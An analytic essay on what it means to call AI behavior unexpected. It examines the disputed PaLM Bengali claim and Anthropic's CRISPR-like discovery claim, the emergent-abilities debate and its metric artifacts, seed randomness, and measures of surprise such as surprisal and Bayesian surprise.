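# Surprise and the Observer in Claims about Unexpected AI Behavior

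## What is being claimed when AI behavior is called unexpected?

Engineers, executives and journalists often describe something an artificial intelligence (AI) system did as unexpected. They may mean that its makers had predicted something else, that its makers had never considered the matter, or only that the speaker heard about it late. Each of these claims needs different evidence. A surprise can be used to warn that nobody can foresee what the next system will do, but it can also be used as advertising. Two episodes, from 2023 and 2026, show what it takes to determine exactly what is being claimed.

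### The Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023 the CBS program *60 Minutes* interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and several colleagues. The transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, opens with talk of "machines that can teach themselves superhuman skills". The correspondent Scott Pelley later said that some AI systems were acquiring skills "that they weren't expected to have" (quoted in Virtualization Review, 2023). His example was a Google program that had adapted on its own to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, added that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". The *60 Minutes* tweet about the segment, which Futurism reproduced, described AI that "unexpectedly teaches itself a new skill".

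Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had earlier co-led Google's AI ethics team, looked into the statement and wrote the next day that "it appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). She thought the program was Google's chatbot, Bard, but a CBS spokesperson then told The Daily Beast that the clip concerned a separate program, PaLM. Knowing which program it was made it possible to check the claim. PaLM is a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of text, and according to BuzzFeed News, Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's collection.

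Google did train PaLM on Bengali, and even that small a share of the training data can still be a lot of text. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), a survey, puts PaLM's training data at 780 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), about 22% of them not English. If the Bengali share is a share of tokens, it comes to roughly 200 million. Even at five tokens to a Bengali word, that is 40 million words, or about four hundred books of 100,000 words each.

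Even with the correction, a smaller surprise would have been reasonable, though it is not the one CBS broadcast. Someone who knew the figure could still have doubted that four hundred books' worth of Bengali, in a collection nearly four thousand times larger, would be enough for translation.

### The CRISPR-like repeats

The 2026 case depends on the word "novel". On 23 September Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) attributes only "high-level direction" to the company's scientists. CRISPR is a pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA that became the basis of a gene-editing tool.

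*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team gave Claude a single brief to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task in many steps, then ran for 21.5 hours and 949 sessions without human input. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of candidate partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side path, when one agent processing the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that a repeat pattern was visible "by eye". The agent went on to count the repeats, check whether they matched any known system and look for earlier papers describing them. The function of the system it found is still unknown.

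Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his unpublished work described the same pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 8 October 2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) noted that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

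Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he could not demonstrate it. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports the explanation Mestre prefers, that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, made a similar point, observing that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, thought the shift was real because an agent had started from a broad direction and decided for itself which features of the data were worth pursuing. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings because Mestre's work is unpublished.

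### Outcome, observer, time, information

Both arguments become easier to follow once the claim has all its parts:

> Outcome O was improbable for observer A, at time t, given information I.

In symbols, P(O | I) was small, where P stands for the probabilities that A held at t. "Small" does not specify a threshold, and a 10% event is much less surprising than a one-in-a-million event. Surprisal, a logarithmic measure, puts both on one scale. The observer is the person, group, market or method whose expectations the claim refers to. Changing any of the four parts can make a true claim false.

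The first question is which outcome is being called unexpected. "Translates all of Bengali" is a much stronger description than "gives usable translations of some Bengali sentences", and AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) includes the linguist Emily Bender's question of how anyone could test the stronger one. The tweet said the program spoke a language it had never trained on, which did not happen, so there is no probability to assess. In the enzyme case, the probability depends on how broadly the outcome is described. A specialist would probably have been close to certain that a search of 1.9 billion clusters would turn up *some* odd arrangement of genes and repeats. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes one biologist's viral post, which said that finding such things is often the easy part. But for nearly everyone,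 it was improbable that the search would turn up *this* arrangement, in the way that a particular lottery winner is improbable although somebody usually wins. A third outcome, "agents find it from one brief, with no human input for 21 hours", is about the agents and hardly about viruses.

Whether a finding is unexpected depends on the observer, even within one profession. Recul reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Mestre, if his account is right, already knew the pattern existed. Both are outside researchers with deep knowledge of the field.

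The same observer can find a behavior unexpected at one time and not at another. If the Copenhagen team began studying these structures in 2022, the pattern could have surprised its members in 2021 but not in 2026. In PaLM's case, "unexpected" could refer to what people expected at any of at least three times: before Google trained the model, after training but before anybody tried Bengali, or after the first few prompts had worked. Manyika's "we discovered" best fits the second of these, when the relevant facts about the data were already fixed.

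In the Bengali dispute, how surprising the result is depends mostly on what the observer knows about the training data. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an observer thinks usable translation is 80% likely if the data contained a fair amount of Bengali and 1% likely if it contained none. A viewer who believed Pelley would give the outcome a 1% chance and be astonished, while a reader of the data breakdown would give it 80% and not be surprised. Someone who has not seen the breakdown and gives only a 10% chance that the data contained Bengali would put the probability of the outcome at 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089, or about 9%, and would also be surprised. But once the outcome occurs, that person's probability that the data contained Bengali rises to 0.08 / 0.089, or about 90%, so the sensible response to the surprise is to check the data.

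M. Alex O. Vasilescu, an MIT researcher quoted in The Daily Beast, reasoned this way, arguing that a response in Bengali was impossible unless the training data included Bengali or an overlapping language such as Assamese or Hindi. Mestre reasons similarly. He finds the result implausible given the information Anthropic described, so he doubts the description. His inference is weaker than Vasilescu's because agents that can search through raw DNA could plausibly have found the same pattern independently, and the detailed record of the search makes this more plausible.

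The phrase "given information I" is ambiguous, and speakers seldom say which meaning they intend. It can refer to what the observer actually had in mind or to what the observer could have known by looking. Manyika may not have known that PaLM's data included Bengali; AIwire reports Mitchell's remarks on how little Google knew about its own training data. On the first reading, Manyika's surprise could be genuine. On the second, it reflects what a senior executive hadn't read and tells us very little about PaLM. The term *information set* covers both readings here, so anyone making a careful claim has to specify which one they mean.

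### What a lab could have predicted

Specifying the time and the information requires a rough picture of how companies make these systems. A *training run* is a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data better. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The *pretraining loss* is its average error in these predictions, which the training team watches throughout the run. *Later training* turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent, using other material such as example answers, human ratings of answers, or problems whose solutions a computer can check.

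Loss is a poor guide to what a user would notice, so researchers measure that with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model might answer 62% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. A team can predict its next model's loss fairly well without having any idea whether the model will translate Bengali.

It also helps to distinguish capability from behavior. A *capability* is something a system can do under suitable conditions, such as with the right prompt or tools, while *behavior* is what it does in the conditions it actually encounters. The Bengali claim was about a capability that could have gone unnoticed for months because no one had typed a Bengali prompt. If PaLM had started replying in Bengali to questions in English, its behavior would have been surprising, and almost as surprising to people who knew it could write Bengali.

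An expectation about AI behavior can be stated as a *forecast*, which is a probability for a well-defined event by a stated date, such as "70% that the model scores above 60% on this benchmark by June". If an event given a 10% probability happens, that alone doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Over many forecasts, though, events given 10% should happen about one time in ten. The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*. Probabilities that researchers ask people for before the outcome is known are called *elicited forecasts*. The *reference forecast* is whichever stated prediction one judges an outcome against.

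Neither dispute seems to have involved a prediction made beforehand. In the published accounts, nobody at Google points to an earlier estimate that PaLM would fail at Bengali, and nobody at Anthropic cites a probability that agents would find a new system within a day. The claims rest on judgments made afterwards, as do most anecdotes about surprising AI.

### Whose expectations

Six kinds of observer come up again and again in these arguments, and they differ mainly in what they can see.

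- The training team chooses the data, runs small trial models and watches the loss. It usually has the most information about the model, though not about every field in which somebody will use it.
- Other staff of the lab include executives, product managers and policy people. Manyika, whose post was in technology and society, belongs here. Outsiders easily hear such a person's "we" as the voice of the training team.
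- Outside researchers have published papers, their own tests and their own specialties. They normally know less than the lab about the model, but they can know more about the task, as Mestre may have.
- Trained forecasters practice putting probabilities on questions and have scores to show for it. The ones selected for the strongest records are known as *superforecasters*. Few of them specialize in AI.
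- The public knows what reaches it through news and products. A viewer of *60 Minutes* had Pelley's description and no data table.
- Formal methods turn a specified input into a prediction: a curve fitted to past results and extended, the price in a prediction market, or an AI system that outputs a probability. Their information is easier to state exactly, but somebody still has to choose the method and the input.

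### Words that are not synonyms

Several other words often stand in for "unexpected", and each of them can be true of something that everybody saw coming.

Whether behavior is *unintended* depends on what the makers wanted. No company intends its chatbot to invent facts, but people who have used one for a week expect it to happen sometimes.

A behavior is *untrained-for* if the training was not intended to produce it. Google trained PaLM to predict text and did not train it separately to translate, but earlier language models had already learned to translate to some extent in the same way, so a researcher in the field could well have predicted that PaLM would too.

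Calling something *new* is a claim about the record of what came before, and different observers know different parts of that record. According to Anthropic, the repeats that Claude's agents flagged were new to the published literature, but according to Mestre, they were already known in Copenhagen.

*Sudden* describes the speed of a change. When a company releases a model it has been testing for weeks, its customers get the new abilities overnight, but its staff have already seen the test scores. People debating "emergent" abilities, skills that seem to appear abruptly as models grow, often conflate suddenness with surprise, as Pelley did on air.

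A behavior is *unexplained* when researchers don't know the mechanism that produces it, but it need not surprise them. A researcher who has seen PaLM's training data may be confident that it will translate a Bengali sentence into English without being able to trace how it does so. Pichai told *60 Minutes* that people in the field call part of how these systems work a "black box". Quartz took this remark as confirmation that AI still surprises experts, but it may mean only that they can't fully explain how the systems work.

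## Is the surprise in the observer or in the system?

If a behavior is unexpected only relative to the information someone has, two people can disagree about whether it was unexpected and both be right. Yet researchers use the word "unpredictable" as though it described a property of the system itself, like its size. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this long before language models existed, mostly under the heading of *emergence*, the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack.

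### Missing calculation and missing theory

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he answered, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. Turing thought the critics wrongly assumed that a person who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every line of a program and still have to run it to find out what it prints.

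More careful arithmetic would have prevented Turing's surprises. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) deals with cases where the predictor lacks the necessary theory or facts. Earlier writers had called the liquidity and transparency of water emergent because they thought nobody could have predicted them from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that such a claim is incomplete until it specifies which theory the predictor may use, how the whole is divided into parts, and which properties of the parts count as known. A property of the whole is emergent relative to those choices if nobody can derive it from the permitted facts with the permitted theory. A modern chemist can derive a good deal about water that a chemist of 1800 could not, so a property of water can stop being emergent even though the water has not changed.

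By this standard, Turing's surprises would not involve emergence, because the results followed from what he knew. If a lab merely hasn't worked out what follows from its knowledge, it can fill that gap by running a cheap test. But if no theory connects the training data with the ability, applying the existing theory more carefully won't help.

By the 1990s "emergent" had become a popular label in artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated creatures and robots that behave in lifelike ways. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that people were using the word to attract attention and to excuse themselves from explaining their results. They proposed a test for awarding it:

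1. *Design.* The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
2. *Observation.* An observer who fully knows the design describes the system's overall behavior in a different language.
3. *Surprise.* The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

Langton's ant, one of their cases, is simple enough to follow on squared paper. A simulated ant moves over a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. After thousands of moves that look disorderly, it begins to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. The two rules contain no instruction to build a highway, so the ant passes their test. A wall-following robot fails, because anyone who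 knows that its designer combined wall-seeking with obstacle avoidance can work out what it will do.

The most telling case is a flock of simulated birds, each steering by three simple rules. Ronald and colleagues say the flock was a clear example of emergence when its inventor first described it in 1987. They say one could now argue that it isn't one, because computer animators have used the technique so widely that it no longer surprises anyone. The rules haven't changed, and the researchers accept that the diagnosis of emergence therefore depends on "the sophistication of the observer".

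They based their verdicts on their own reactions, though, without a panel of observers. The observer also reports surprise after seeing the behavior, so nothing prevents exaggeration. Ronald and Sipper (2001) addressed a related worry, that people are easily surprised, by asking how hard the observer has to work to reconcile the behavior with the rules. The 1999 paper suggests a better remedy in passing. Someone who treats emergence as a departure from an observer's model would want to document her expectations first, and the test would then become "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". This is close to requiring a reference forecast, but without probabilities.

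### The objection that surprise is too subjective

De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, objects that surprise brings an unwarranted subjective element into emergence. The objection is appealing because iron becomes magnetic when it cools below a certain temperature whether or not this surprises a physicist. De Haro instead defines emergence without reference to anyone's state of mind, by comparing a detailed theory with a coarser one that approximates it. Emergence occurs when the coarser theory refers to something in the world that the detailed theory does not describe. De Haro applies this definition to the magnetization of iron-like materials, among other cases.

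Others have also looked for an observer-free definition. *The Machine as Data* (2015) faults the 1999 test for ultimately relying on surprise, and proposes asking what kind of language is needed to define the overall pattern. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) bases its definition on the fact that nobody can predict the behavior of some simple deterministic systems without simulating them.

I find no reason to choose between these proposals here.

 

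De Haro's objection counts against using surprise to *define* emergence. Magnetization, for example, can be emergent in De Haro's sense without surprising anyone. The objection does not apply to the claim that something was unexpected, because that claim is about someone's expectations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, accordingly treats surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience.

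A second way to remove the observer is to ask whether prediction is hard in practice or impossible in principle. If it is impossible in principle, it is impossible for everyone, so it doesn't matter who is observing. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers several sciences, Silberstein and McGeever call the two cases epistemological and ontological emergence, while Chalmers calls them weak and strong. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, notes that people use "emergent" for everything from ignorance of a hidden relation to uncomputability.

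Examples of this stronger kind are hard to find. The philosopher C. D. Broad defined emergence in 1925 as a property that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts, and De Haro quotes Broad's admission that he could give no conclusive example. Language models aren't an example either, because a model's output follows by arithmetic from its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), its input and any random draws used in picking words. Training is also a long but finite list of arithmetic steps. Someone with enough time and hardware could therefore find out what a training run will produce by carrying out those steps, which amounts to doing the run. So people who call a model's abilities unpredictable can only mean that they are hard to predict in practice, and what is practical depends on the year, the budget and the method.

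### Emergent abilities and the word "thus"

The same argument resumed in 2022 over large language models. The stakes were higher because a model that gains abilities without warning might gain dangerous ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They wrote that nobody can therefore predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

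One example is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero as training computation grew by several factors of ten. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, showed a similar jump at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

The definition doesn't mention an observer, and we can find out whether a 13-billion-parameter model can add by testing it. The observer enters with the conclusion that follows "thus", which is about a person who has the small models' scores and can only extend the curve. Somebody with other information, such as the contents of the training data or a finer measure of progress, might not have been surprised.

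Wei and colleagues add that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion.

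They also describe a case in which people had written down their expectations. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. PaLM later passed the test with about eight times as much training computation and without the major architectural change that GPT-3's developers had suggested. Because they gave no probability, nobody can calculate how surprised they should have been, but their reasoning shows which outcome they thought less likely.

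### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the scorer gives credit only if all *k* tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is about *pᵏ*. For an answer of ten tokens:

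| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Expected correct answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 60 |

Someone who looks only at the last column sees a model that can't do the task, then one that occasionally can, then one that usually can, even though accuracy per token improved steadily throughout. A small test makes the contrast worse, because on 100 questions the weakest model has a 55% chance of scoring zero.

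Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored answers by exact match, the ability to produce longer ones seemed to appear abruptly as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities labeled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions. They also created apparent emergence in image-recognition models, which improved gradually at classifying single handwritten characters but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set right.

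This is strong evidence that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but weaker evidence that it produced every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea.

One complaint is that the smoother metric may measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000. Anyone using the model to add wants the exact answer, so for them the jump in exact-match scores is a real change in how useful the model is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

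Another objection is that some jumps persist under smooth metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, a squared-error measure. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA, but they used other tasks and plotted the results against model size, so both findings can be correct.

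### Could anyone have dated the jump?

An observer who knew that exact-match scores behave like *pᵏ* would have had reason to expect a steep rise at some point. Its timing is harder to predict, as the table shows. Suppose each model is ten times larger than the one before, and a forecaster has results for only the first two.

Extending the exact-match scores in a straight line gives 0.21 for the third model. A forecaster who knows the metric argument would instead use the loss per token, −ln *p*, and assume that it falls as a power law, as Schaeffer and colleagues do in their illustration. The first two models have losses of 0.51 and 0.22, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by about 0.44. The third model should then have a loss of about 0.097, an accuracy per token of 0.91 and an exact-match score of 0.38.

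The true score is 0.60. The better-informed forecaster is less surprised but still gets the date wrong. The forecast implies that a model would need to be about 26 times the size of the second one to get half its answers right, whereas interpolating between the second and third models gives about 6 times. The whole error comes from the accuracy per token, which was 0.95 instead of the forecast 0.91. Raising accuracy to the tenth power magnifies that difference.

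Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. A model with an average per-token accuracy of 0.6 could have an exact-match score of 0.6, if it gets 60% of the answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, or a score of zero, if every answer contains a few mistakes. To predict when the score will jump, a forecaster would have to think of testing the task, and know how the errors cluster and how per-token accuracy on the task will continue to improve. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six such tasks was improving while the scores stayed near chance, but concluded that they could not use this to predict where the jump would come.

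### The same recipe with a different seed

Some newer work looks for a source of unpredictability that changing the metric doesn't remove. Training starts from random parameter values and usually processes the data in random order. A number called the *seed* determines these random choices, so a researcher can change only the seed, repeat the run, and see whether the result differs.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, runs that handled the longer sums well and runs that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they could see either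 a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. They also ran a test closer to a real language model. Training large models dozens of times would have been too expensive, so they took the existing Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the final layers with 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group that failed to answer in the required format and a group that scored at chance or above. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models landed in the better group. Unlike the scores, the training loss formed a single smooth hump across the 80 seeds. The experiment shows models mainly relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which is very different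 from a new model acquiring a new skill.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the process during training in Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at many stages. They examined five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, at widely different points in training. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

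The researchers also found a cause. The jump coincided with changes in *attention patterns*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. When the researchers inserted the later patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability. A change with an identifiable internal cause is hard to dismiss as an effect of scoring, although these models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are simple.

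The success rate across seeds is a fact about the system. If 70% of seeds succeed at a given size, anyone who repeats the training often enough will measure about 70%, whatever they expected beforehand. An observer who knows this rate but nothing about a particular seed should give it a 70% chance of success, and will still see a failure about three times in ten.

For a particular run, however, the seed and the rest of the recipe fix the outcome, apart from small variations in how parallel chips add numbers. A colleague who has already run that seed knows the result. A better method could also reduce the uncertainty without any change to the models. If researchers learned to recognize a successful run from its first few hours, they could replace the 70% with a probability near one for some runs and near zero for others.

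For the largest models, even the success rate is usually unknown, because repeating the training is expensive. If a new model has an ability that its predecessor lacked, one run of each is not enough to tell whether size or luck made the difference. Luck may matter less as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. However, this was measured on next-token prediction, and agreement was weaker for rare words and for content words such as nouns. A skill that the largest models can only just learn might still depend on the seed, as adding long numbers did for the small ones.

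### Processes that one has to run

Langton's ant suggests another candidate, which computer scientists call *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if the quickest way to learn what it will do is to carry it out step by step, so no observer, however clever, can know the result early. Irreducibility, where it exists, is a property of the process, and Zwirn bases an observer-free account of emergence on it.

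Irreducibility is hard to demonstrate, since the lack of a known shortcut may only mean that nobody has found one yet. Whether a run is predictable also depends on which of its results one asks about. An irreducible process may still be predictable in outline, just as a model's pretraining loss is easier to forecast than its particular abilities.

An unpredictable outcome isn't always very surprising. A fair coin toss is unpredictable, for example, but heads is not astonishing. Similarly, an observer who knows that a process has only two possible outcomes, and that it can't be predicted without running it, might give each outcome a probability of one half and be only mildly surprised by either. An observer is greatly surprised only if they gave the actual outcome a low probability, either because they were wrongly confident in a different one or because there were very many possibilities.

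### Breaks in a trend

A trend can also bend for reasons unrelated to scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Caballero and others that performance follows a series of power laws joined at breaks. They allow that some emergent abilities may be genuine breaks of this kind, while others come from the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These changes are hard to attribute to any single metric, though the evidence again comes from small models.

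The clearest example is mathematical. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage view, and it is, because a model with too few layers fails no matter who observes it. The break is entirely in the system, but whether it surprises someone still depends on what they already know. A person who knows the minimum can say in advance which models will fail, and will not be surprised when a model with enough layers succeeds.

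With language models, researchers rarely have a result like that. If the scores of smaller models show no sign of a coming break, extending the curve will mislead everyone who has only those scores. Someone who can inspect the attention patterns or repeat the run with other seeds may do better. Anyone who calls a break unforeseeable therefore has to specify which data and method they mean. Hempel and Oppenheim required something similar of people who called the properties of water emergent.

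## How can surprise be expressed as a number?

Once a claim specifies the observer, the data and the method, one can put a number on the surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 formulas for doing so, most of which come from research on how brains respond to unexpected events. It sorts them by how much one has to know about the observer's beliefs. Some formulas require only the observer's best guess, some require the probability the observer gave to what happened, and others require the observer's whole set of beliefs about what produces the outcomes.

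The first three measures in this table roughly match those groups. The fourth is common in writing about AI and uses no probabilities. In each formula, *x* is the outcome.

| Measure | What one needs to know | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the forecast | Best guess μ and spread σ | (x − μ) / σ |
| Surprisal | Probability P(x) of what happened | −log₂ P(x) |
| Bayesian surprise | Belief in each hypothesis before (p) and after (q) the outcome | Sum of q × log₂(q / p) over the hypotheses |
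| Years ahead of trend | Trend line's value T on that date and its yearly slope b | (x − T) / b |

### Distance and surprisal

In an invented example, a new model scores 62 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100. Observer A had forecast 40 with a standard deviation of 10. If A's beliefs follow the bell-shaped normal curve, A gave about a two-in-three chance to a score between 30 and 50. Observer B had forecast 58 with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 2.2 standard deviations above A's forecast and 0.5 above B's. On the normal curve, A gave a 1.4% chance to a score of 62 or more, and B gave 31%.

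The percentages depend on the shape of the curve. If A had stated only a mean and a standard deviation, the chance of a miss of at least 2.2 standard deviations in either direction could be as high as 21%, compared with 2.8% on the normal curve.

A vague forecast also makes the distance small. Someone who had predicted "50, give or take 20" would be only 0.6 standard deviations off, almost as close as B, despite having said much less about where the score would fall.

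Surprisal corrects for this, because a vague forecaster spreads probability over many scores and has little left for the right one. Surprisal is 1 bit for an event with a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. If the benchmark reports whole points, A gave a probability of 0.35% to a score of exactly 62, which is 8.1 bits. B gave it 4.4%, or 4.5 bits, and the vague forecaster gave it 1.7%, or 5.9 bits.

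These figures depend on how finely the benchmark divides its scores. If it reported tenths of a point, each exact score would be about ten times less likely, and everyone's surprisal would rise by 3.3 bits. If the question were only whether the model would reach 60, A's surprisal would be 5.5 bits and B's 1.3. So "8.1 bits" means little without the list of possible outcomes. The gap between A and B varies less: it is 3.6 bits for whole points or tenths and 4.1 bits for the yes-or-no question.

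Surprisal also doesn't indicate whether a result was higher or lower than expected. A score of 18 would have given A the same 8.1 bits as a score of 62, though a team worried about dangerous capabilities would react very differently to the two.

### Bayesian surprise

Observer C doubts that AI is progressing quickly and gives "fast progress" a probability of 10%. C thinks a score of 60 or more is 60% likely if progress is fast and 10% likely if it isn't. C's overall probability of a score of 60 or more is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the score of 62 gives C about 2.7 bits of surprisal. C's probability of fast progress then rises from 10% to 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%.

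Bayesian surprise is the size of that change. The standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of how much each belief has grown or shrunk, using the new beliefs as weights:

> 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.9) = 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 bits

The other 2.3 bits of surprisal did not change C's beliefs. A high score was far from certain even if progress was fast, and C still thinks slow progress is more likely. In general, Bayesian surprise equals the outcome's surprisal minus its average surprisal under the hypotheses, weighted by the updated beliefs.

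Another observer might think the score depends on luck, such as the random seed, and give a high score a 15% chance whether progress is fast or slow. This observer would have the same 2.7 bits of surprisal as C but a Bayesian surprise of zero.

Anyone who reports a Bayesian surprise figure should also state the direction of the calculation. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), which credits the measure to Itti and Baldi, uses the old beliefs as weights. This gives C a figure of 0.33 bits. The paper adds this to the surprisal to get a "raw surprise", which for C would be 3.1 bits.

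C had named a rival hypothesis in advance. For observers who suspect only that something may have changed, Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure called *Bayes factor surprise*. It is the outcome's probability under the observer's initial beliefs divided by its probability under their current ones. Suppose A and B based their forecasts on the old pattern holding, but each allowed a 10% chance that it had broken, in which case any score from 0 to 100 was equally likely. For A, the ratio is about 1% / 0.35%, or 2.8, so the score should raise A's belief that AI progress has changed course from 10% to 24%. For B, the ratio is about 1% / 4.4%, or 0.23, so the same score should lower that belief from 10% to about 2.5%.

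### Years ahead of trend

Suppose scores on the invented benchmark have been rising by 8 points a year, and the trend line was at 50 on the day the model scored 62. The model was 12 points above the line, or 1.5 years ahead of trend.

This is easy to grasp and has a direction, but it doesn't measure how improbable the result was. A gap of 12 points is extraordinary if models usually land within 2 points of the line and ordinary if they often miss it by 15, yet the answer is 1.5 years in both cases. A shallow slope also inflates the answer. On a benchmark that had been rising by one point a year, the same gap would equal 12 years.

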